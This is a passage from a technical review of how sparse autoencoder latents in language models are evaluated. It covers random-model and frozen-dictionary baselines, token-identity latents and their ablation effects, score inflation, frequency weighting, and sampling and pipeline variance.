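A high score for a random model can be accurate. The explanation of the "vegetables" latent in a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B is correct, and it scores well because the scorer can apply it successfully. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that a dictionary may describe that computation faithfully.

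A simple calculation shows why the structure survives. Suppose an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a larger set, plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions and the noise but not the coefficients. In the simplest case, $z$ has a single 1 that marks the current token, and $D$ is the embedding table. The direction for "papers" is $e_{\text{papers}}$ before the multiplication and $We_{\text{papers}}$ after it. A dictionary can learn a latent for either direction, whether $W$ is trained or random.

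Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random MLP. The output still had sparse structure, and in some tests it looked sparser than the input. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Preservation seems to account better for interpretability scores, because an explanation can predict a latent's activations only if they correspond to something in the text, and sparse structure that the network creates from noise does not.

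The random-model result therefore counts against inferring from a high average score that a dictionary has found something the model learned, but it is not evidence that the scorer makes mistakes. For this reason, Heap and colleagues recommended random baselines as a routine check at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, along with direct measures of how abstract latents are. They do not argue that dictionaries for trained models find nothing more than dictionaries for random models.

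For the same reason, subtracting the random model's score from the trained model's does not give a corrected score. A trained model also represents the current token, so its token-identity latents are as real as the random model's. In the sample above, the subtraction would give about zero, even though the trained model has latents for house numbers and surnames that the random versions lack.

### Freezing parts of the dictionary

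Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and asked how much of the dictionary has to be learned. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents trained on 500 million tokens. They compare ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- In a frozen decoder, every latent's direction $d_i$ stays at a random starting value, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
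- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random. The dictionary learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations and scored them by detection, using 50 activating passages and 50 random ones for each of 200 latents per dictionary. The fully trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88, each from a single training run. If individual scores vary about as much as in the Pythia sample, a difference of 0.02 is close to the smallest that can be detected with 200 latents per dictionary.

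Token identity may not explain this result. Among the best-scoring latents of the restricted dictionaries, Korznikov and colleagues found descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and time expressions about future events and deadlines. These are broader than a latent for "papers". Some could still be fixed groups of tokens, since a latent for units of measurement, for instance, may need no context. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure token entropy or compare the latents with a token baseline, so the share of token-identity latents in their dictionaries is unknown.

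A simpler explanation for the soft-frozen score is that the encoder was free to learn. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and an interpretability score depends on when that happens. The language model was also fully trained, so its activations contained abstract concepts for the encoder to detect.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting value $r$ can be written as

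$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ has length 1 and $u$ is any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose $u$ to point almost exactly at a feature, which gives $d$ a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, some 30 times the typical value for a random direction.

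Korznikov and colleagues argue that the dictionary can't be finding features near its starting directions, because the chance that a given feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any of them is below $10^{-315}$. But that calculation only covers near-perfect matches, and a latent can be useful with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature. When they required latents to stay within a cosine of 0.95 of their starting directions, the share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.785 to 0.691. Even this tighter limit allows a latent a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction. An interpretability score at the tighter limit would be more informative about truly random directions, but they don't report one.

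They base the limit of 0.8 on how an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary trains. After 5 percent of the training steps, it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. This supports their suggestion that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with small changes to random directions, but it doesn't rule out that these changes carry information about features.

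The frozen encoder is a stricter test of the interpretability score because it fixes what each latent responds to. The score does distinguish the frozen-encoder dictionary from the fully trained one. Only about 30 percent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. The latents above 0.7 could include many token-identity latents, since a random direction may happen to lie close to the activations of one common token. Computing the token entropy of these high-scoring latents would be an easy way to check.

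A separate experiment with artificial data fits the idea that dictionaries tend to learn frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others, and trained four kinds of dictionary with 3,200 latents each. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Common tokens are among the most frequent features of real text. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of real text.

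### Running the baselines and reading the results

A baseline is informative only if it shares the text, layer, width, sparsity, training length and scoring pipeline of the dictionary under study. For a random-model baseline, one can replace each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, or shuffle its entries, and then train a new dictionary on the activations. A new dictionary is needed because the directions in the trained model's dictionary would not fit the new activations. It is cleaner to randomize the embeddings too, and a second run with the trained embeddings shows whether they contribute to the scores. The control uses a new embedding drawn at every position, both in training the dictionary and in scoring it.

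Korznikov and colleagues recommend starting the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder from directions drawn uniformly at random. The frozen decoder does better with random directions that follow the covariance of the real activations, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens. If a soft-frozen direction has moved too far after a training step, they reset it to the nearest permitted direction.

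The baselines require a moderate amount of compute for small models. On one A100 GPU, Heap and colleagues needed about an hour per version for Pythia-70M and 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B, and each dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours. Scoring more latents is usually a better use of money than adding another baseline. Given the spread in the Pythia sample, reducing the margin of error on a difference in scores to 0.02 requires about 230 latents per dictionary.

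| Baseline | If its score is close to the real one | If its score is much lower |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | The average is no evidence of anything the model learned | Trained activations are easier to explain, for reasons still to identify |
| New embedding at every occurrence | The test gives away answers | The score depends on the text, as it should |
| Frozen or soft-frozen decoder | The score does not depend on fully learned directions | Learning the directions also improves what latents respond to |
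| Frozen encoder | Even random response patterns are easy to explain | Learning what to respond to makes latents easier to explain |

A large gap between the trained and random models' scores is encouraging but doesn't prove that the trained dictionary has abstract latents. The explainer might make more mistakes on the random model, like the one it made for "IFT". Scoring the random model's latents again with "the word X" as the explanation would show whether this is the case. The trained dictionary could also have better token-identity latents, each covering one word, while the random model's latents combine several.

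Two dictionaries can have similar average scores because both consist of token-identity latents, or because one has easily explained token latents and the other has good explanations of harder latents. Computing token entropy or the token baseline for the same scored latents distinguishes these cases. Korznikov and colleagues advise reading the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring a single pass or failure. In their tests, the fully trained dictionary had significantly better reconstruction than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, while classifiers built on single latents were significantly more accurate in 21.

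## Whether the model uses token-identity latents

A random model does nothing useful with the token identity in its activations, but a trained model needs it. A trained model can hardly predict what follows "papers" unless its later layers have access to the identity of the current word. A latent for "papers" may therefore describe something the model relies on. Its explanation, "the word 'papers'", is also correct and complete, so it should score highly.

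Latents that look like by-products of training can reflect meaningful information. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, and found that many of them reflect information such as position in the text or part of speech.

A model can use the word "papers" without depending on the "papers" latent. The same information may also be in other latents, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Cho and colleagues tested this by removing latents one at a time, a method called ablation.

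### Subtracting one latent

Cho and colleagues ran 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, through each model. They chose latents by comparing decoder directions with token embeddings. Wherever a chosen latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream,

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

and ran the remaining layers on $x'$. They then measured the change in the logit of the latent's token $t$, which is the model's raw score for $t$ as the next token:

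$$\Delta z_t = z_t(x') - z_t(x).$$

They averaged this over all positions where the latent was active and dropped latents with fewer than five such positions. If the other logits stay the same, a change of $\Delta z_t$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{\Delta z_t}$, so a change of $-0.1$ lowers them by about 10 percent.

Subtracting any vector could disturb the model, so they also removed random latents from the same dictionary that were not token-identity latents. The average activation of these controls, when active, was between half and twice that of the latent under test. For each layer, they used a one-sided Mann-Whitney test to check whether the changes from removing token-identity latents tended to be more negative than those from removing controls.

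With 208 layers to test, chance alone would give about ten results below $p = 0.05$. Cho and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{208} \times 0.05 .$$

The result with that p-value and all those with smaller ones count as significant, and on average no more than about 5 percent of them should be false positives. After the correction, 178 of the 208 layers remained significant, which puts the cut-off at about 0.043.

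| Model and dictionaries | Significant layers | Median change, token-identity latents | Median change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.0004 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.0004 |
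| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.0012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.0000 |

Of the 30 layers that missed the cut-off, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B. The effect is consistent but usually small. Removing the median latent lowers its token's odds by less than 3 percent in every row except Llama's, where it lowers them by 31 percent. The averages are larger than the medians because a minority of latents have strong effects.

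### What else could lower the logit

In some models the logit would fall almost automatically. GPT-2 and Gemma use one table of vectors for both input embeddings and output logits, while Llama 3 uses two, as *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes. With a single table, and if later layers don't react to the subtraction, the change is roughly

$$\Delta z_t \approx -\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_t)}{s},$$

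where $s$ is the scale of the final normalization. Cho and colleagues selected latents for which $d_i$ points towards $e_t$, so the product $d_i \cdot e_t$ is positive and the logit has to fall. A significant result in Gemma is therefore partly a consequence of the selection.

They tried to rule this out with a second set of controls, whose decoder directions were about as similar to the token's embedding as those of the latents under test. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, removing these controls changed the logit by a median of +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the token-identity latents. But the formula predicts a drop for any active latent with such a direction. The most likely reason the controls showed no drop is that most of them were inactive, or nearly so, at the positions tested. Removing them would then have subtracted little, which would make the comparison too easy.

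Llama provides better evidence because the direct effect in the formula should be close to zero. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in models with two tables, such as Llama. The large drop in Llama must therefore come mostly from later layers that process the latent's contribution. In layer 1, removing the selected latents lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, but removing the unselected latents with the most similar directions also lowered it, by 1.32. Some of those unselected latents may be for the same word, since the selection rule takes no more than about 1 percent of a layer's latents.

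Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied latents whose decoder directions favour a cluster of similar output tokens, such as "Trust", "trusted" and "distrust". For each latent, they cut off its most activating passage at the point of peak activation, then removed either that latent or, as a control, another latent active at the same position. Across eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change in the top token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

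They also used KL divergence to measure the change in the whole next-token distribution. This avoids a weakness of raw logits, which can all fall by the same amount without changing any probability. Gao and colleagues subtract the median change across the vocabulary for this reason. The median divergence was 0.02 to 0.38 for the chosen latents and at most 0.005 for the controls.

However, Liu and Deng matched the two latents' decoder vector lengths but not their activations. The chosen latent was at its peak activation, while the control may have been only weakly active. A fair control would be active at the same position and have a similar value of $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the vector that the experiment subtracts.

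### A latent for "short" that helps with spelling

The ablations by Cho and colleagues measure the token's logit at the latent's own position, where the model is predicting the next token. For "papers", that logit reflects how strongly the model predicts a second "papers" immediately after the first, which is seldom a likely continuation. A more natural test is a task that requires the model to use the word's identity.

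In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, after a few solved examples. They scored the answer by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short". A different latent, which activates only on variants of "short", was active instead, and removing it lowered the score far more than removing any other latent.

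They then removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent and repeated the ablation. The large effect disappeared. The model had therefore relied on the "starts with S" direction in this latent for the first letter of the word.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can depend on a token-identity latent, although it is a single case. The explanation "the word 'short'" correctly describes when the latent is active but leaves out the spelling information that the latent supplies. A scorer that correctly applies the explanation "starts with S" to the more general latent will wrongly expect that latent to be active on "short". Absorption can therefore give the narrow latent an excellent score while lowering the score of the more general one.

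### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, the direct effect on the logit grows with depth. For the GemmaScope dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B, the average change is −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. For the BatchTopK dictionaries, it goes from −0.006 to −0.182. The rank correlation between depth and effect size is 0.70 for GemmaScope and 0.97 for BatchTopK, where 1 would mean that every layer has a larger effect than the one before. In Gemma-2-9B, it is 0.81.

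In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect is instead largest in layer 1, at −1.83, stays mostly between −0.4 and −1.0 through the middle layers, and shrinks to −0.11 in the second-to-last layer.

The difference is probably because Llama has separate tables for input embeddings and output vectors, while Gemma uses one table for both. Liu and Deng compared each latent's encoder weights with the input embeddings and its decoder weights with the output vectors. In Llama, early latents match input tokens and late ones match output tokens. In Gemma, the selection also includes late latents that predict a token. For example, Cho and colleagues assign a latent in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B to the token "al". Its explanation on Neuronpedia is "the word et", which suggests that it is active on "et" and helps the model predict "al". Removing it lowers the logit of "al", as expected, but this doesn't show that the latent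 detects "al". Some of the growth with depth may therefore come from a change in the kind of latent selected.

Ablations in early layers disturb later layers more than ablations in late layers do. Cho and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to an intermediate layer's activations to see which tokens score highest. In the four sets of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, the total disturbance was 4 to 16 times larger for the first quarter of the layers than for the last. But in a model with 26 layers, those in the first quarter also have seven to nine times as many layers after them as those in the last. If the totals are sums over later layers, this alone could account for most of the ratios.

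Whether the model appears to use a latent also depends on where the effect is measured. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the spelling task, removing latents at the word's own position has no effect in later layers, because the model has already moved the information to the position where it answers. A latent in a later layer can therefore strongly affect the prediction at its own position without affecting a later answer about the word.

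### Differences between dictionary families

Cho and colleagues also measured how far the token's rank moved under the logit lens at the layer where the latent was ablated. They counted a latent as "recovered" if the rank after ablation was no worse than twice the original, with a minimum allowance of five places. High recovery is meant to show that other latents carry the same information.

Recovery was 62 to 71 percent for GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models and 96 to 98 percent for LlamaScope. GemmaScope's recovery was also high on Gemma-3-1B, at 91 percent, although BatchTopK's on the same model was 68 percent. In the Gemma models, removing a token-identity latent significantly disturbed at least one later layer for 92 to 100 percent of starting layers, compared with only 31 percent in Llama and 34 percent in DeepSeek. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant.

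The word "recovery" is misleading because no later layer has run, so nothing could have compensated for the removal. The measure also suits Llama badly. Its early activations are not in the form that the output table takes as input, so the current token may rank very low even before the latents are removed. A token that falls from 30,000th to 50,000th place counts as recovered. If LlamaScope latents were redundant, removing them should hardly affect the final output, yet Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest median drop in the table above. The high recovery rate may be due more to the logit lens than to redundancy.

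No experiment separates the effect of the LlamaScope family from the effect of the models it was trained on. Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families only on GPT-2 and Gemma, although they describe differences "on the same base model". The confounds in the 46-fold prevalence gap, such as training text and dictionary width, also apply here.

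Comparisons within one model show that the dictionary matters. In 627 cases, GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a latent for the same token in the same layer of the same Gemma model. The BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers almost twice as much, though recovery was about the same, at 66 and 68 percent. The activation function doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. In a separate test on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with equal widths, JumpReLU latents had a larger effect than TopK latents, the opposite of what would be expected if TopK-style designs generally produced larger effects.

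Sparsity also affects the size of the ablation effect, at least for TopK. In the same language model, removing a token-identity latent changed the logit by −0.152 on average with 25 active latents per token, but by only −0.036 with 100. When fewer latents are active, each one carries more of the activation, so the size of the effect depends on how the dictionary divides the activation among its latents.

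### Causal effects and explanation scores

The ablations and the spelling test are good evidence that the model uses information from at least some token-identity latents, so these latents shouldn't be dismissed as artefacts. But being used by the model does not make them abstract. Among the token categories that Cho and colleagues compare, numbers and digits have the largest average effect (−0.522), followed by function words (−0.220), while content nouns average only −0.063. A dictionary full of latents for single digits could have a high interpretability score and strong causal effects without representing any concept broader than a digit.

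A causal effect is also weak evidence that training found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries to edit facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73. Even dictionaries with decoder directions fixed at random scored between 0.57 and 0.62. These edits change many latents at once, so they are not direct evidence about ablating single latents, but they show that useful interventions don't require fully learned directions.

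Nor can an interpretability score stand in for an ablation. The score depends only on when a latent is active, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence does not generally determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose a function $F$ gives the model's output for an activation $x$, and natural text never varies the activations along some direction $\zeta$. Then, for any observed activation $x_1$, the function

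$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on all natural text. The two functions differ as soon as an intervention moves the activation along $\zeta$. Any score based on natural text would be identical for both, whatever the intervention does.

The two kinds of measurement are only loosely related. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* compared interpretability scores with performance at steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. Across 90 dictionaries, the rank correlation was 0.30, so the dictionary with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation fell to about zero when the comparison used only the latents with the strongest effect on the model's next-token predictions.

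## Measuring the inflation and reporting token latents separately

The amount that token-identity latents add to a dictionary's average score $S$ depends on their prevalence $p$ and on the gap between their mean score $s_T$ and the other latents' mean score $s_C$:

$$I = S - s_C = p\,(s_T - s_C).$$

If token-identity latents score 0.25 higher on average than other latents, a prevalence of 40 percent adds 0.10 to the overall average. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate a range for GPT-2 Small with 40 percent at its middle. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48 percent for dictionaries from the same set, which would add only 0.004. Whether the inflation matters therefore depends on how token-identity latents are defined.

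A strict definition of token latents also lowers the measured inflation, because the token latents it excludes are counted with the other latents and raise their mean score. Suppose 40 percent of latents depend only on the token and score 0.95, the rest score 0.70, and the definition covers only 1.48 percent of the dictionary. The overall mean is 0.80 and the remaining latents average 0.798, so the measured inflation is 0.002 instead of 0.10.

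### How large the gap could be

No published study appears to report average scores separately for token-identity latents and the rest. The closest evidence is the relation between token entropy and fuzzing score in the work of Heap and colleagues. In their small sample from the trained Pythia-6.9B, the score changes by about 0.03 for every 0.1 of entropy, so latents half a unit of entropy apart would differ by about 0.15. If 40 percent of latents were token-identity latents, that difference would add 0.06 to the average score. This estimate is very rough because most of the low-entropy latents in the sample come from early layers, and depth may explain part of the difference.

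The spread of scores gives an upper limit. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores over all latents, the difference between the two groups contributes $p(1-p)(s_T-s_C)^2$ to the variance $\sigma^2$. It can't contribute more than the whole, so

$$I \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For a dictionary of Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.086 for detection scores and 0.255 for simulation scores. If 40 percent of its latents were token-identity latents, they could raise the average detection score by at most 0.07 and the average simulation score by at most 0.21. The actual increases would be smaller, because much of the spread comes from noise and from differences within each group. At that prevalence, the average scores of token-identity latents and other latents could differ by 0.25 for simulation but not for detection.

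### A reversed ranking

Inflation matters most when it changes which of two dictionaries looks better. The following numbers are illustrations, not measurements. In dictionary X, 40 percent of latents are token-identity latents with a mean score of 0.95, and the rest average 0.70. In dictionary Y, only 5 percent are token-identity latents, also with a mean of 0.95, and the rest average 0.75. Then

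$$S_X = 0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.80,$$

$$S_Y = 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.75 \approx 0.76.$$

X's non-token latents score 0.05 lower than Y's, but X has the higher overall average because its inflation is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for Y.

One remedy is to recompute both averages with the same share of token-identity latents, much as demographers adjust for age when they compare death rates across populations. At a 20 percent share, X averages 0.75 and Y averages 0.79. The 20 percent is arbitrary, but Y has the higher average whenever both dictionaries are given the same share below 100 percent, because their token-identity latents score the same and Y's other latents score higher.

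### Separate averages and token baselines

The most direct solution is to publish $p$, $s_T$ and $s_C$, or to group the latents into bands by token entropy and report each band's mean score and size. Heap and colleagues provide the token-entropy measure and call for reporting how abstract latents are, but they don't publish averages by band. Grouping latents by how much of their variance the token explains would be safer, because contextual latents can also have low token entropy.

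Ma and colleagues give an example of reporting more than two groups, although they report counts instead of interpretability scores. They sorted 100 latents from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B by how strongly inserted tokens activated them. On one set of reasoning traces, 2 were token-driven, 18 partially so, 36 weakly so and 44 context-dependent. They then used a language model to help examine 40 context-dependent latents from their two datasets, and found none that tracked reasoning. Many responded to formal sentence structure, discourse markers or a field's vocabulary. A high score for the contextual group can therefore come from fairly superficial patterns.

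Another option is to report how much an explanation gains over a token baseline, a comparison that Bills and colleagues made for neurons. For latent $i$, with explanation score $s_i$ and baseline score $b_i$, the gain is $s_i - b_i$. A token-identity latent with a good explanation gains about zero, so the average gain over a dictionary is roughly

$$\bar g \approx (1-p)\,\bar g_C ,$$

where $\bar g_C$ is the average gain for the other latents. This still depends on prevalence, but now token-identity latents lower the result. If the other latents gain 0.20 in both dictionaries, X averages 0.12 and Y averages 0.19. The average gain should therefore cover only the other latents, tested on same-token negatives.

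### Rating complexity separately

A high score shows that a latent follows its explanation consistently, but the explanation may describe something trivial. Rating the complexity of the pattern separately, as Dooms and Wilhelm did by hand, would show which high-scoring latents are trivial.

*Beyond Token Scale* tries a simpler version on a larger sample. It compares ordinary dictionaries for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with dictionaries that encode the average activation over a stretch of text, called a chunk. For each dictionary it reports two results:

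- The interpretability score tests 1,000 explanations on four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens each. A latent's score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. An explanation so broad that the judge accepts everything scores zero.
- The high-level fraction is the share of 1,000 randomly chosen latents that the judge assigns to a concept instead of a surface rule.

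The high-level fraction was 17.2 percent for a BatchTopK dictionary and 34.8 percent for one trained to reconstruct chunk averages. With 1,000 latents each, the margins of error are about 2 and 3 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Token identity is only one kind of surface rule, so the remaining 82.8 percent of the BatchTopK latents is not an estimate of the share that track token identity. The two results also don't show how well the high-level latents score, because the interpretability score averages over all the sampled explanations. Combining the results would require reporting the score separately for latents that pass and fail the concept test.

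### Weighting latents by how often they are active

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers also report an average weighted by frequency. If latent $i$ is active on a share $\pi_i$ of tokens, this average is

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i s_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

They were concerned about latents that are active on a large share of tokens and hard to interpret. They describe an extreme dictionary with $M$ latents for activations with $N$ entries. $N$ of the latents reconstruct everything, and the other $M-N$ each respond to a different pair of tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, $N$ is 3,584, so in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, about 97 percent would respond to token pairs. If the token-pair latents score 0.95 and the others 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.94. But at most one token-pair latent is active at any position, while thousands of the others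 may be, so the weighted average is only about 0.50.

Weighting by frequency also limits how much token-identity latents can inflate the score. The frequencies $\pi_i$ add up to the dictionary's L0. If each vocabulary item has no more than one token-identity latent, at most one is active at any position, so together they receive at most $1/\text{L0}$ of the weight. With an L0 of 50, that is 2 percent, even if they make up 40 percent of the dictionary. The inflation would then fall from 0.10 to at most 0.005 for a gap of 0.25. The limit is higher if several latents respond to the same token.

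Smith and colleagues tried weighting on dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK dictionaries scored slightly higher than JumpReLU ones. The weighted averages showed that most dictionaries became harder to interpret as L0 increased. A JumpReLU dictionary with an extra penalty on frequently active latents tended to score better than the standard version.

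Weighting can still mislead. Smith and colleagues warn that the extra penalty may simply split a frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. The weighted average also doesn't show how much of the dictionary consists of token-identity latents.

A frequency-weighted average can also be much noisier than an unweighted one. Suppose a sample has 990 latents that are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens and 10 that are each active on 20 percent. Those 10 receive two thirds of the weight, and the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 22 latents. Sampling latents in proportion to their frequency and then taking an unweighted average avoids most of this problem.

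The randomized baselines that Heap and colleagues recommend can't divide a trained model's score between token-identity latents and the rest.

### Sampling error

All of these figures require a large enough sample of latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the *SAEBench* interpretability test on the same GemmaScope dictionary five times with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that when two dictionaries are compared using one run each, a difference of less than 0.016 is unreliable. An inflation of 0.004 is well below this threshold, while an inflation of 0.10 is about six times the threshold.

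Individual scores are much less precise. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on 14 passages, so a latent whose explanation is right 84 percent of the time could have a standard error of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{14}} \approx 0.10 .$$

A latent that scores 0.95 is hard to distinguish from one that scores 0.85. Latents should be classified by their activations, never by their scores, because selecting high-scoring latents as "easy" would create a gap between the groups' scores out of noise.

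If $n$ is the number of latents in the sample and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of scores within each group, the standard error of the inflation is approximately

$$\text{SE}(I) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[p(1-p)(s_T-s_C)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\sigma_w^2\right]} .$$

With $\sigma_w = 0.12$ and 1,000 latents, the inflation with 95 percent margins is $0.10 \pm 0.01$ for X and $0.010 \pm 0.003$ for Y. With 100 latents, the margins grow to 0.03 and 0.01. Y's sample would then contain only about five token-identity latents, too few to estimate their mean score usefully. Scoring extra token-identity latents would help, as long as the overall average still weights them by their true prevalence.

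A larger sample doesn't correct the ranking of X and Y. With 1,000 latents from each, the difference between their overall averages is $0.04 \pm 0.013$, which would confirm that X has the higher average.

Training is another source of variation in the scores. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the versions that could be reliably distinguished from chance variation, and the interpretability score was not one of them.

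### Variation from the scoring pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues asked how much scores depend on the pipeline rather than the dictionary. Using one layer of Pythia-160M and one of the multilingual model Apertus-8B, they compared four text collections, five random draws of activating examples, two explainers, three rewordings of each explanation, and three dictionary designs (ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). The table gives the percentage of variation in scores attributed to each of these five factors.

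| Test and model | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The pipeline accounts for far more variation than the architecture does in every row. The main text gives somewhat different percentages, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores, but the conclusion is the same.

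Variation in individual latents can cancel out in an average, so these shares don't show how much the average changes. On Pythia, the average detection score ranged only from 0.611 to 0.629 across the five draws, and from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four text collections. Changing the text could therefore produce most of the 0.04 difference between X and Y, while a new draw would have a smaller effect.

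Simulation was much less stable, with averages from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. For one latent, five draws produced nearly identical explanations but simulation scores from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. However, van der Ben and colleagues print a simulation prompt that calls for one number per passage, not one per token. Correlations over a few passages are noisy, so ordinary per-token simulation may be more stable.

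Designs can have different average scores even when architecture accounts for a small share of the variation in scores. The Matryoshka and ReLU dictionaries' average simulation scores on Pythia differed by 0.44 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was about 0.25, as it was for the BatchTopK dictionary on the same text, the averages differed by about 0.11. Van der Ben and colleagues did not measure token dependence, so a different mix of latents in each dictionary could have contributed to this difference or hidden a larger one.

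The choice of text also affects which latents receive a score. Of 300 latents sampled from the Pythia dictionary, 258 were active at least once in 10,000 short passages from the Pile, a large text collection, but only 215 were active in the same amount of Wikipedia. In the Pile, 143 had at least ten activating passages. The passages contain 320,000 tokens, so a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about three times. Requiring ten passages would exclude a latent that fires only on that word, and would change the prevalence of token latents among those that remain. Prevalence should therefore be measured on the same latents as the scores.

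Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the text, the sampling of examples, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It has no entry for token dependence. For stability, they suggest the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, and advise caution if it is below 0.5. The ICC across draws was only 0.18 for detection on Pythia.

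### The reported advantage of transcoders

Counting token latents separately would help explain one of the larger score differences in the literature. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders trained on MLP outputs with transcoders for the same MLPs. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. All the dictionaries in the table below have 32 active latents per token. Each cell gives the autoencoder's score first, then the skip transcoder's.

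| Model | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% / 80.9% | 74.6% / 86.4% | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% / 83.8% | 78.4% / 89.5% | 0.35 / 0.51 |
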